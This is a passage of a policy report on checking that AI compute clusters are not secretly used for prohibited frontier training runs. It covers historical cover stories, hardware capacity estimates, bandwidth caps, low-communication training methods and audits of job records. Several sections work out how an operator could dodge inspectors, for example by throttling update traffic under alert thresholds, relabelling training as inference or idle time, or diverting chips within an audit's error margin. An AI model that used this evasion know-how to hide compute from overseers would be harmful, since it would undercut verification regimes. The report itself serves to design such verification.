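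Klein had better evidence of what the equipment did than of which programme it belonged to. He first connected it with Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme, then decided it was part of something much bigger. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who looked at the documents for Wired News, suggested that the room might be for managing the network or carrying out lawful wiretaps, although the restriction to NSA-cleared staff made him suspicious. AT&T argued that the equipment could be used entirely for lawful surveillance.

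Restricted access can have an ordinary explanation. The editor of TELECOM Digest, which reprinted the Wired News article, recalled that Illinois Bell had closed one or two floors of its Chicago building to most telephone workers in the 1970s while it installed electronic switches. Similarly, a network engineer at a cluster might be able to show that a group of chips is being used for AI training, but couldn't tell from the cabling whether the operator has a permit for it.

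### People whose approval the project needed

Google hid Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, more by keeping quiet about it than by giving staff a false purpose. According to The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018), executives briefed only a few hundred of the company's 88,000 staff, kept the teams apart and often took no written notes at high-level meetings. They warned some of those who knew that they could lose their jobs if they talked about it.

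Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's business in China, may also have misled Dragonfly's staff about who supported the project. He told them that Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, had told Chinese officials he wanted Google to re-enter the market. The staff were told not to discuss this with Brin, who later said he had known nothing about Dragonfly.

Google's rules required a privacy review of every new product, so at least one sceptic had to know the plan. Yonatan Zunger, a senior engineer, was given the review in January 2017. When his colleagues told Beaumont what they wanted to check, he replied, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions." The review team's report warned that Google would become part of China's system of policing and surveillance. Zunger planned to present it to the company's leaders, but the meeting went ahead without him, and he left Google that year. He said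 afterwards that he could not have signed off on the project in good conscience. It continued without his approval, and most employees heard of it only when The Intercept revealed it in August 2018.

The privacy team then had more success. The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018) reported that Dragonfly's engineers had been studying what people searched for on a Chinese website that Google owned. The privacy team should have reviewed this but learned of it from the press. After its members confronted the executives in charge, the engineers lost access to the data, and one source said that this had stopped progress. Publicity must have helped the team, but its objection also deprived the project of data it needed, which Zunger's report had not done.

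Once employees outside the project knew that Dragonfly existed, they found other evidence of it. In The Intercept (2018), a research scientist who had resigned in protest described how colleagues searched Google's source code, most of which any engineer could read. Although managers had kept much of Dragonfly separate, they found a blacklist that contained the phrase "human rights". Some of this code had presumably been there before the leak, when few people had a reason to search for it. Storage administrators who never look at what their largest files contain could likewise miss evidence of covert training.

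The same approach was much less conclusive when employees tried to find out whether Google had stopped work on Dragonfly. The Intercept (2019) reported that a group of them had counted about 500 changes to the project's code in December and more than 400 in January and February. About 100 workers were still assigned to its budget line, or "cost center". The group concluded that development was probably continuing, but the engineers may only have been finishing what they had started, and one source with knowledge of the project believed it was dead. *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2019) reports that a Google vice president told senators in July 2019 that the company had "terminated" the project. Counts of jobs or files at a cluster could mislead an inspector in the same way if nobody examines what the jobs and files are.

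### Hidden owners and replica servers

Secrecy is already normal in the data-centre business. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025), an NBC News report, reviews more than 30 data-centre proposals in 14 states. In most of them, local officials had signed non-disclosure agreements and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies. The sociologist Eric Bonds found such agreements in 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centres. The industry says it wants to keep its plans from competitors, which is plausible. Other kinds of development use these agreements too.

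Honest companies usually hide who the owner is, and sometimes, in the early stages, that the building will be a data centre. This is very different from hiding a prohibited use, but it means an inspector can't treat secrecy alone as evidence against an operator.

The secrecy often fails when a project needs something from people outside it. Near Tucson, Arizona, an agreement bound county officials to secrecy about an Amazon project. The city's leaders were not informed until late in the process, although its utilities would have supplied the water and power. After a leak and a public outcry, the city council rejected the project. In Kentucky, officials refused requests for records about a proposed data centre, but a power cooperative's filings mentioned a new customer with a "2.2 gigawatt data center load". A power supplier has to know how much electricity a customer will need, even if it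 doesn't know what the customer will compute.

Corporate records can identify an owner too. Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* traced J5 LLC to Meta through a filing that listed a building at Meta's headquarters as the company's address and a former senior Facebook lawyer as its manager. It linked other companies to Meta through a recurring signatory and two firms' identical incorporation dates.

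If a cluster's operator claims to rent chips to outside customers, an inspector could use similar methods to check whether those customers are independent of the operator. However, a shared signatory is weak evidence on its own. The signatory in this case worked for a corporate services firm and was an officer of 78 companies, only six of which Hunterbrook linked to data centres. It is unconfirmed whether Meta had any connection to one of those six.

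In March 2026 the US government unsealed an indictment charging three men with conspiring to send servers with restricted AI chips to China through a company in Southeast Asia, which bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas so that the manufacturer's compliance team would think the real servers were still in storage. They allegedly reused some of the replicas for an inspection by the US Commerce Department.

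The indictment doesn't name the manufacturer, but Supermicro has acknowledged that all three men are associated with it, according to *Deception, ‘dummy servers’ enabled Supermicro AI diversion scheme, US alleges* (Rubenfeld, 2026). The indictment's claims are allegations. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes an earlier case of alleged false paperwork and fake contracts, but doesn't mention staged machines.

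A replica might satisfy an inspector who counts boxes and reads labels, but not one who tries to run a computation on it. This matters for an AI agreement if an operator could move chips from a declared site to a hidden one. If the operator instead trains covertly inside a declared cluster, the chips are real and would pass any test of whether they work, so the cover story is a lie about what they do between visits.

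### How far the pattern carries over to a cluster

These cases suggest that a cover story usually holds among people who can learn a task without learning its purpose, and usually fails when somebody understands the equipment or has to approve the work. But a project can stay secret even after some of its staff see through the story. Pasechnik came to understand what his laboratory was doing and Zunger knew what Dragonfly was for, but that wasn't enough to expose either project at the time. Klein, by contrast, had documents he could take away and people outside the company who were willing to use them. Regular interviews would at least give a cluster's staff somebody to tell.

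Approval is a weaker safeguard than the rule implies, because executives can bypass a reviewer, as they did with Zunger. Tucson's council had more leverage because it could withhold water and electricity. When an operator cites an internal review as evidence of honesty, an inspector should ask what the reviewers had the power to stop.

The evidence is also biased, since it comes from projects that became public. Engineers who were deceived to the very end of a project would have had nothing to report. It is also easy to say in hindsight that Klein understood the equipment, but we don't know what the other technicians in the building made of the new cabinet.

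The comparison with Room 641A is weakest on the hardware. A splitter only copies traffic, so a technician who recognised it had learned most of what mattered. A technician who recognises an accelerator still does not know whether it is being used for covert training. Evidence of training also disappears more easily, because a splitter cabinet stays in place until somebody removes it, while a finished training job may leave only records that the operator controls.

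Other differences favour the inspector. The operators at Oak Ridge had no idea what a uranium plant should look like, whereas many data-centre engineers have worked at other clusters and know how an ordinary inference service behaves. Oak Ridge also had the powers of a wartime government over its staff, and Biopreparat had those of a police state. A commercial cloud company lacks such powers, though a state running its own cluster might have them. Outsiders, such as foreign physicists, also had no right to question the staff regularly in any of these projects.

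## Whether the declared hardware could train a frontier model

An inspector can first check whether a cluster's hardware could have carried out a prohibited run. If it could not, it hardly matters whether the operator's story is true. Scher and Thiergart therefore want inspectors to set aside facilities that could not support a large run and concentrate on the rest. But few large clusters are strictly incapable of one, so the inspector usually has to estimate how long a run would take, then judge whether an operator would wait that long and could keep it secret in the meantime.

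### What the estimate depends on

Training mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer, whereas many simulations need 64 bits, and a machine's speed differs greatly between the two. The TOP500 ranking of supercomputers uses a 64-bit test, on which Switzerland's Alps reaches about 434 petaFLOP per second (a petaFLOP is 10^15 FLOP). *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) gives its 16-bit peak as 10,644 petaFLOP per second. For three other European machines, JUPITER, Leonardo and LUMI, the 16-bit figure is 12 to 23 times the 64-bit one. Part of the gap exists because the ranking uses measured speeds and the 16-bit figures are theoretical, but an inspector who relied on the ranking would still badly underestimate these machines' capacity for AI training.

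Training also needs more memory than inference. Serving a model in 16-bit numbers takes two bytes for each parameter (weight). Training it with a standard method takes at least 16, according to Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora*. The extra bytes hold the gradients (the calculated changes to the weights), a more precise copy of the weights, and some running statistics. A trillion-parameter model therefore fills about 25 H100s during inference and 200 during training. Any cluster with thousands of chips has that much memory, but a small isolated group may not.

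*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), changes the draft treaty's definition of a cluster that must be registered. The old definition set a threshold on computing power, equal to 16 H100s. The new one also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, which is enough to train about 80 billion parameters at 16 bytes per parameter. MIRI estimates from simulations that, under the new definition, training on a secret network of small unregistered clusters would cost nearly twice as much and require five times as many clusters.

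Training sends two kinds of traffic over the links between chips. Each copy of a large model is split across a group of chips, which pass intermediate results to one another many times per step. Many copies work on different data and combine their gradients after each step. The traffic within a copy usually needs the fastest links. On Alps, a chip can send 150 GB per second to each of its three neighbours in the same machine but only 25 GB per second to the rest of the system. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 connects 72 chips in one rack, with 1.8 TB per second for each chip.

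How much a slower network slows training depends on the software. Raffi and colleagues reproduced the traffic of several training methods on supercomputers, with timed pauses in place of the calculations. One method spent less than 10% of its time communicating, while another often spent more than 70% when it used many chips. The pauses were shorter than real calculations would be, so these shares are probably too high, but an inspector can't use cable speeds alone to rule out training.

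Storage would rarely prevent a cluster from training a frontier model. By Vooturi and colleagues' figures, a checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model would take roughly 14 TB, and the Alps supercomputer has 100,000 TB of hard disks.

The last factor is utilisation, which the 20,000-chip example assumed to be 40% of peak speed. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 on H100s. Newer hardware can have lower utilisation and still train faster. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for a run on Nvidia's B300s, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. But 21% of a B300's peak is about 4.7 × 10^14 FLOP per second, more than the example assumes for an H100.

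### Scientific supercomputers

Published results show that scientific machines can train large models, although most of the impressive figures come from short tests. Frontier, a US government machine at Oak Ridge, uses AMD chips. According to *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2023), a trillion-parameter model reached 32% of peak there, with each copy spread over 512 GPUs, but the researchers ran it for only ten steps. A later benchmark in *Democratizing AI* (2025) used 32,768 GPUs for a 320-billion-parameter model and reached 22%. (Both count each half of AMD's double chip as one GPU.)

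Researchers have also properly trained smaller models on these machines. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes a model trained on Frontier with 795 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 21 segments of up to 12 hours. On Aurora, a US machine with Intel chips, Vooturi and colleagues spread a 220-billion-parameter model over 12,288 GPU tiles and kept about 90% of the speed per tile, but they trained it on only 100 billion tokens. A common estimate is that training takes six FLOP per token for each parameter in use. This model uses 10 billion parameters at a time, so its training took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the draft treaty's limit.

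The strongest evidence comes from Alps, a general-purpose scientific supercomputer. Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre used it in a public research project to train Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The run took about three months on up to 4,096 Nvidia GH200 chips, a little over a third of those in the machine. *Apertus* (2025) reports a total of 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, which is nearly seven times what the draft treaty would allow.

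*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) reports 723 tokens per second per GPU, which works out to about 31% of peak. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports 20–33% for a successor model of the same size. These rates are lower than Llama's, but the difference is too small to be a safeguard against covert training.

Preparing the cluster for training took a lot of work. A fault in the operating system crashed machines during long jobs, the network software delayed control messages, and other users' jobs slowed the shared storage until the team moved its training data to faster disks. Engineers from Nvidia and HPE, which supplied the hardware, helped fix these problems. An operator that secretly converted a scientific cluster would probably need similar help, so the suppliers' engineers could be useful witnesses. A second project on the same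 cluster would be easier to start, though, because the fixes already exist.

Coles and colleagues also explain that Alps keeps climate, simulation and AI work on separate platforms, but that staff can move machines between them by changing labels in software. Staff did this to speed up work on Apertus. An inspector should therefore count every suitable chip on the site, not only those the operator assigns to AI.

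Most other public runs were much smaller. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) describes a run on France's Jean Zay supercomputer that used 574,564 H100-hours and about 2.3 trillion tokens, or roughly 10^23 FLOP. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports experiments on Japan's ABCI 3.0 with a corpus of about 125 billion tokens. A model would need over a trillion active parameters to reach 10^24 FLOP on so little data. But small runs mostly reflect how much computing time scientists could get, rather than what the hardware could do. Lucie used only about 5% of a year's chip-hours on its part of Jean Zay.

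Leading AI companies don't usually publish the size of their training runs, so the best available comparison is a test by Nvidia. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports training an internal model with 2 trillion parameters at 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP per second on 12,288 GB300s. That is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP a day, enough to repeat the whole Apertus run in six days. At the same throughput per chip, 100,000 GB300s would reach 10^27 FLOP in under four months. Frontier runs in 2026 could plausibly range from 10^26 FLOP to somewhat above 10^27.

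The table shows how long several machines would take to complete a run at the draft treaty's limit and the 10^26 run in the example. The times for the European machines are based on an extrapolated 30% utilisation across the whole system. Raffi and colleagues found that some training methods lost about a quarter of their efficiency on JUPITER when the job covered most of the machine's network.

| Machine | Useful FLOP per second | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
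|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo (Italy) | 1.3 × 10^18 | 9 days | 2.4 years |
| LUMI (Finland) | 1.4 × 10^18 | 8 days | 2.3 years |
| Frontier, the 32,768 GPUs in the benchmark | 1.4 × 10^18 | 8 days | 2.3 years |
| Alps (Switzerland) | 3.2 × 10^18 | 4 days | 1 year |
| JUPITER (Germany) | 7.0 × 10^18 | 40 hours | 5½ months |
| The example's 20,000 H100-class chips | 8.0 × 10^18 | 35 hours | 145 days |
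| Nvidia's 12,288 GB300s | 1.3 × 10^19 | 21 hours | 3 months |

All of these machines could exceed the draft limit over a long holiday. A 10^26 FLOP training run would occupy the whole of any of the older ones for more than two years. That would leave no time for science, and somebody would notice, so the older machines look fairly safe at that scale. JUPITER could finish the same run in less than six months.

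### Machines built for inference

A chip sold mainly for inference can usually train models too, since the arithmetic is the same. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory has a cluster of H100-NVLs, a version of the H100 that Nvidia marketed for serving language models, with fast links only between pairs of chips. *Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes how researchers there trained a model on 256 of them. The model had only 350 million parameters and would easily fit on one chip, so the result is weak evidence about models that have to be split across chips. Scher and Thiergart list inference-only chips among the technologies that still need development.

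The network between racks is a better place to look, because copies of a model exchange far more data when they train together than when they serve users. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Its gradients come to about 1.3 TB per step in 16-bit numbers, so if a step takes ten seconds, each copy has to send and receive more than 100 GB per second. A rack of 72 chips serving the same model produces at most about 10,000 tokens per second per chip, which at two bytes per token is 1.4 MB per second for the whole rack.

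This gap is the basis for a proposal to cap the traffic between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and an outside connection just good enough to carry users' text. The operator could still serve customers, but the groups could not efficiently train a model together.

Suppose that the cap is 10 MB per second, which leaves a comfortable margin above 1.4. A full update to a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, is 10^12 bytes:

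10^12 bytes ÷ (10^7 bytes per second) = 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours

An ordinary run needs such an exchange at every step. If a step normally takes ten seconds, the cap makes training about 10,000 times slower, and the 145-day run in the example would take nearly 4,000 years.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested their proposed limit of 1 MB per second on traffic between machines, using two machines with two A100s each. Training an 8-billion-parameter model and a smaller one produced 2–3 GB per second, while answering text questions produced around 10 kB per second. Image generation came closest to the limit, with peaks of 700 kB per second, and video generation needed less because each clip takes so long to compute. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the limit, so an agreement would have to exempt loading or have the inspector check each model as it is loaded.

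Four chips can't represent a commercial service, and frontier companies may have inference systems that send much more data between racks. The measuring software also ran on the operator's own machines, where the operator could easily falsify its reports. A serious version would need hardware that the inspector trusts on every link, including those for storage and management. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention that Amodo has prototyped a limiter that runs on separate network processors.

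A cap between racks does not restrict training inside a rack, and racks have become very powerful. At the speed per chip that Fan and colleagues measured, a single rack of 72 GB300s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about five months. Scher and Thiergart's group of 128 chips, if they were H100s, would take a little over seven months to do the same. Either would need more than 40 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The cap therefore suits an agreement with a high limit on training compute much better than it suits the draft treaty.

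### Training methods that communicate less

The 4,000-year calculation assumes that the copies exchange full updates at every step, but they don't have to. In a method called DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy for many steps and then shares only the overall change. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried this with 500 steps between exchanges, total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. Their monitor still detected the training because each exchange caused a spike of 150–200 MB per second. An operator could send the same data more slowly, so they also recommend an alert when total volume reaches 2 GB per hour. Sending the run's 100 GB undetected would then take at least 50 hours, which would inconvenience the operator but hardly prevent the training.

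*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) introduces SparseLoCo, which also compresses the changes. It sends only the largest 64 of every 4,096 values, rounded to two bits each, and saves the remainder to add to later updates. This makes an update about 146 times smaller than it would be in 32-bit numbers.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest demonstration, a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet. Up to 20 participants at a time, most with eight Nvidia B200s, trained for 20 minutes between data exchanges. Each exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips spent 94.5% of the time computing, though not necessarily at peak speed. An earlier project, INTELLECT-1, reached only 82% with a much smaller model.

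These efficiency figures may be slightly optimistic. Based on the compression settings, each update should be about 2 GB, which would take more than two minutes to send at the stated upload limit of 110 megabits per second, not 70 seconds. Some of the transfer may have overlapped with training, or some participants may have had faster connections.

The model performed reasonably well. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on almost twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% against Llama 2's 84.3%. The comparison isn't controlled, as Lidin and colleagues acknowledge, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the two models were trained on different data. A better test would train the same 72-billion-parameter model on the same data with and without the compression.

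Scale is the larger uncertainty. Training Covenant took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half of the draft treaty's limit and about a two-hundredth of the run in the example. An operator who divided 20,000 chips into groups of 128 would have 156 groups, compared with Covenant's 20. With Covenant's settings, those groups would together process about 61 million tokens per step. Apertus used about 17 million, and the 2023 paper on Frontier warns that training can fail when this number gets too large. The operator could give each group less data per step, but would then have to exchange updates more often for the same amount of training.

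Under the cap, sending updates would also take much longer than training. With SparseLoCo's compression, an update to a trillion-parameter model is about 27 GB and takes 46 minutes to send at 10 MB per second. If the groups exchange updates every 30 steps, as Covenant did, they train for only five minutes between exchanges, so sending alone makes the run about ten times slower. Downloading takes even longer, because each group in Covenant's design downloads the updates from all the others. This takes over 14 hours per exchange with 20 groups and about five days with 156. A server could shorten the downloads by adding the updates together first, but the sum of many sparse updates is no longer sparse, and compressing it again might harm the model.

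A cheater would probably respond by exchanging updates less often. With 500 steps between exchanges, sending the compressed updates would lengthen the run by only about half, and most of the remaining delay would come from the downloads. Lidin and colleagues say that INTELLECT-1's longer interval of 100 steps reduced performance somewhat. Nobody has shown that a trillion-parameter model learns well with 500 steps, heavy compression and more than a hundred groups, but research is moving quickly and a treaty might have to last for decades. An inspector should make sure the cap covers traffic in both directions and expect to tighten it.

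### How far the hardware supports each story

The claim that a cluster is used for inference is most credible when the racks have no fast network between them and the inspector controls a cap on the remaining bandwidth. These conditions nearly rule out a training run above a limit of around 10^26 FLOP, at least with the training methods demonstrated so far. They don't rule out every way of improving a model. Reinforcement learning consists largely of rollouts, which would stay under the cap like any other inference, and some methods adjust only a small fraction of the weights, so they send little data between racks.

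If the racks have a fast network, the inspector can ask the operator to disconnect it or accept a cap on its bandwidth. An honest inference company should lose little by agreeing, though it may have to rearrange its software first. The operator in the 100,000-chip example would have to refuse or give up the secret run. A refusal wouldn't prove cheating, but the operator should then be able to show which part of the service needs the bandwidth.

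A fast network isn't evidence against a claim of cloud rental or scientific computing, because customers who train models and scientists who run large simulations need one. Chips can still count against a scientific story if they are fast at 16-bit arithmetic but slow at the 64-bit arithmetic that the declared simulations use. But a machine like Alps or JUPITER is fast at both, so its hardware is equally consistent with an honest operator and a dishonest one.

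An operator might also point to weaknesses such as older chips, shared storage or low utilisation, but these mostly slow a training run rather than prevent it. A slower run gives inspectors more time to find it and staff more time to disclose it.

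## Checking job schedules and compute accounts

When a cluster has hardware that could train a frontier model, the inspector needs evidence of what the cluster has been used for. The operator's job records are the obvious place to start, since every large cluster needs some to share machines among users and charge for their use. These records can be good evidence of how many chips a job used and for how long, but they are much weaker evidence of what the job was for.

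### From a submitted job to a usage report

Slurm is the job scheduler on many scientific supercomputers. To run a job, a user submits a script specifying how many machines it needs, for how long, and which project to charge. Slurm puts the job in a queue, starts it when suitable machines are free and records when it ends. The record goes into a log file or a database, depending on the operator's settings, according to the *sacct* manual page from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm. A separate Slurm command uses these records to report total usage by user, project or cluster.

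Kubernetes, which many companies use to run online services, works differently. An engineer describes a service and says how many copies to run, and Kubernetes finds machines for them and replaces any copies that fail. A service may have no planned end and no budget of hours. By default Kubernetes deletes its record of events after an hour, so an operator has to add other software to keep long-term accounts. An inspector should find out when the operator started keeping them.

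Under either system, people supply some facts about a job and the machines record others. The Slurm fields listed on linuxmanpag.es include a job name, a comment and an account in the first group, and the number of machines, the elapsed time and the energy consumed in the second.

| Fact about the job | Where it comes from | Who could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Name and comment | The user types them | The user |
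| Project or account | The user chooses from the projects open to them | The user, or a manager who can move jobs between accounts |
| Purpose | The project's application or contract | Whoever wrote or approved it |
| User | The login that submitted the job | Anyone who shares the login |
| Machines and duration | The scheduler | Administrators of the scheduler or its database |
| Energy | Sensors, if the operator collects their readings | Whoever controls the machines |

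The job records a user can see depend on that user's privileges. Root, the system's most privileged user, sees all users' records by default, according to Ubuntu's *sacct* page. An inspector needs a complete export, because a search from an ordinary account might leave out other people's jobs without warning.

Privileged staff can also change records. According to the copy of Slurm's manual at RPTU, a German university, a "coordinator" can reassign other people's jobs to a different account within their part of the organisation. The same management command can alter a job's comment and its record of the resources it used. Chip readings are no safer if the operator is the suspect. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) points out that someone who controls the host machine can reset, forge or suppress an H100's counters. An ordinary user therefore can't simply type in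 a measured field, but the operator might still falsify it.

Disguising a job's purpose doesn't require any of this tampering. *Workload Analysis of Blue Waters* (2017) breaks down the use of an American supercomputer by field of science, but it assigns each job the field of the project it ran under. If a materials science project had trained a language model, the hours would still have counted as materials science. The scheduler would have charged the right number of hours to the right project, so every total would have been correct. The operator of a commercial cluster could hide training under a label such as "customer inference" in the same way.

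Honest operators' accounts contain oddities too. SchedMD warns that if jobs can share machines, some settings make recorded use exceed actual use, and the log may contain messages about "more allocated time than is possible". Slurm also divides the idle time in a reservation evenly among the accounts with access to it, so a customer can have hours on record without having run anything. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered* page says its cluster's records show that a job used a GPU but not which model of GPU. An inspector should read the settings before drawing conclusions from the totals.

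### Making the chip-hours add up

The basic test of a cluster's accounts is an identity:

installed chip-hours = declared use + idle time + unexplained remainder

In a 30-day month, the example cluster of 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours, and the 20,000 chips in the secret run use 14.4 million of them. If the operator omits the run but reports everything else truthfully, the remainder is 14.4 million chip-hours. But the operator can reduce the remainder to zero by reporting those hours as inference or idle time, or by declaring only 80,000 chips. The inspector therefore has to check every other figure in the account against something the operator didn't write.

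Slurm has its own version of the identity, but it is of limited use as a check because it always balances. Slurm's usage report divides a cluster's time into allocated, down, planned down, idle and planned, according to ManKier's *sreport*, and defines idle time as whatever is left over. In a sample that a user posted to a mailing list, *Determining Cluster Usage Rate*, 81.93% of processor time was allocated, 15.85% idle and 2.22% reserved, which adds up to 100%. If an administrator started a job by hand, without the scheduler, its processor time would count as idle. A rack that Slurm doesn't manage would not appear in the report.

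*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides an audit of a company's computing into two tasks. Auditors first check that the computing they can see matches the claimed allocation, then check that no computing is happening outside their view. For a single cluster, the second task starts with establishing the total installed computing capacity. An inspector can count chips, compare serial numbers with purchase records and have a random selection of chips run a test computation, which would expose replicas. Clusters with several kinds of chip also need an agreed conversion into a common unit, or the operator could declare its fastest chips as slower ones.

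To check declared use, the inspector has to ask whether the work happened and whether it needed as many chip-hours as the operator recorded. Invoices and recomputation help with the first question, but the second is easier to overlook. Suppose 80,000 chips do real work for customers and the operator's records spread that work over 100,000. Every job is genuine, but each has a quarter more chip-hours on record than it used. The honest training runs mentioned earlier achieved about 20% to 43% of peak speed, so an inspector could mistake an excess of a quarter for mediocre engineering. Baker and colleagues list estimating how efficiently a given workload should run on a given cluster as an open research problem. They would compare the resulting total with readings from physical sensors, such as power meters.

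Idle time is easier to test. The inspector can pick some supposedly idle machines at random and ask the operator to run a short computation on them immediately. An idle machine can start at once, whereas taking a machine out of a large training run would probably interrupt the run. Machines reported to be out of order should have repair tickets and orders for parts.

All these checks would be stronger if the inspector did not depend on the operator's logs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes using a cluster's inputs and outputs to produce evidence that no undeclared workload ran there. The operator must not be able to tamper with how this evidence is produced. The method would not show whether the declared work obeys the rules, so an audit of purposes would still be needed.

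### Which hours to examine first

For most of the work a company declares, someone outside the company has a matching record, such as a customer's invoice. The main exceptions are spare machines, downtime, internal research and confidential customers, so these are the best places to start checking.

Clusters need spares because chips fail, and they need time for maintenance. The number of idle chips should be reasonable, and which chips are idle should change over time, because real failures affect different machines at different times and repairs end. If the same 6,000 chips are "down" for months, or a new rack is still "awaiting use" long after delivery, the operator should be able to explain why.

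With internal research, the same organisation requests the machines, approves the request and uses them, so there are no invoices to compare. An inspector can instead ask to see the code and data, speak to the researchers, and check whether the results justify the machine hours.

Confidential customers are harder to check, because the operator may have a contractual duty to say little about them and, if they encrypt their work, may know little. Even open scientific systems have trouble identifying their users. Simakov, White and colleagues (2018), in *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD*, studied a group of American research supercomputers that accepted some jobs through "science gateways", websites that submit work for many scientists under one shared account. The two gateways that used the most computing time supplied details of the individual user for fewer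 than 60% of their jobs, because of incomplete reporting rather than cheating. A cloud reseller could leave the same gap in a cluster's accounts.

A secret training run could also appear in the accounts as 40 customers with 500 chips each. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist study developers who split or modify their workloads to avoid regulation, and base a detection method on what cloud providers can realistically observe. One possible sign is that jobs from supposedly independent customers start, pause and resume together, since the parts of one training run usually have to do this and independent customers have little reason to.

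### Dean and Larsen's disclosure scheme

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), by two researchers at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is the most concrete recent plan for such accounts. It proposes that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power, perhaps every two weeks, and shift some of it away from research that makes AI more capable. The plan aims to slow the whole industry rather than specifically to catch secret training runs, but the same records would serve both purposes.

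Each company would log all its work in a database. Every entry would list the chip-hours, chip type and period, plus details that depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | Who is responsible | What ran | Links to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner | Code and datasets | Jobs and agents it started; the agent that started it |
| Inference for customers | Customer's key or login | Model, number of tokens, usually the transcript | Whether it feeds into training |
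| Internal inference | Key | Model, number of tokens, usually the transcript | Whether it feeds into training; AI research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner | Model, number of tokens, usually the transcript | The work it monitors |

The company would not log transcripts where it has promised to retain no data, which is another reason to examine confidential customers early. The links between jobs may be the most useful part for detecting a cover story. A false job name needs no supporting detail, but an operator that records a training run as internal inference has to invent a model, a number of tokens and a reason for them, and keep these consistent with the jobs before and after it.

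Next, the company would sort the entries using both AI and human judgement, and estimate its idle computing. It would publish the share of computing in each category, its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that a third-party auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it says do not advance capabilities, chosen in proportion to the computing they use. The auditor would verify the disclosure.

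Sampling in proportion to computing is a good idea because an operator then gains nothing by splitting a false project into many small ones. If false entries make up a share *f* of the hours in the pool, the chance that a sample of 30 includes at least one is roughly 1 − (1 − *f*)^30. That is 99.9% when *f* is 20% and 84% when it is 6%. With a fresh sample every two weeks, a false entry would almost certainly be drawn within a month or two, even at 6%.

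But selecting a false project only helps if the auditor can tell it is false, which may be hard because the company writes the description. The sample also omits most of the cluster because it covers only non-capabilities research, which takes up 4% of the computing in Dean and Larsen's example of a disclosure. Another 19% serves customers and 7% is idle, so a run disguised as customer service or idle machines would never be sampled. An inspector worried about cover stories should sample from every category and ask to see the code and outputs behind each entry.

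Dean and Larsen say that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong incentives to cheat. This figure is an estimate for a proposed audit. In the version on their group's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) add that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

They also want companies to report through a channel with penalties for false statements, such as their financial disclosures. Executives and directors would then have a personal reason to check the figures. That might expose a conspiracy among lower-level employees, but it would do little if executives were involved, and even less if a government ran the cluster itself.

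### What a 6% error leaves room for

The 20,000 chips in the example are 20% of the cluster, more than three times the margin. A more cautious operator could divert 6,000, which an auditor with a 6% error might not notice. At the same speed per chip as before:

6,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second = 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second

10^26 FLOP ÷ (2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second) = 4.2 × 10^7 seconds, or about 480 days

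The run would take more than three times as long as with 20,000 chips, which leaves time for at least five rounds of quarterly interviews. Under the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, however, a 6% error is far too large, because the 6,000 chips would pass that limit in under five days.

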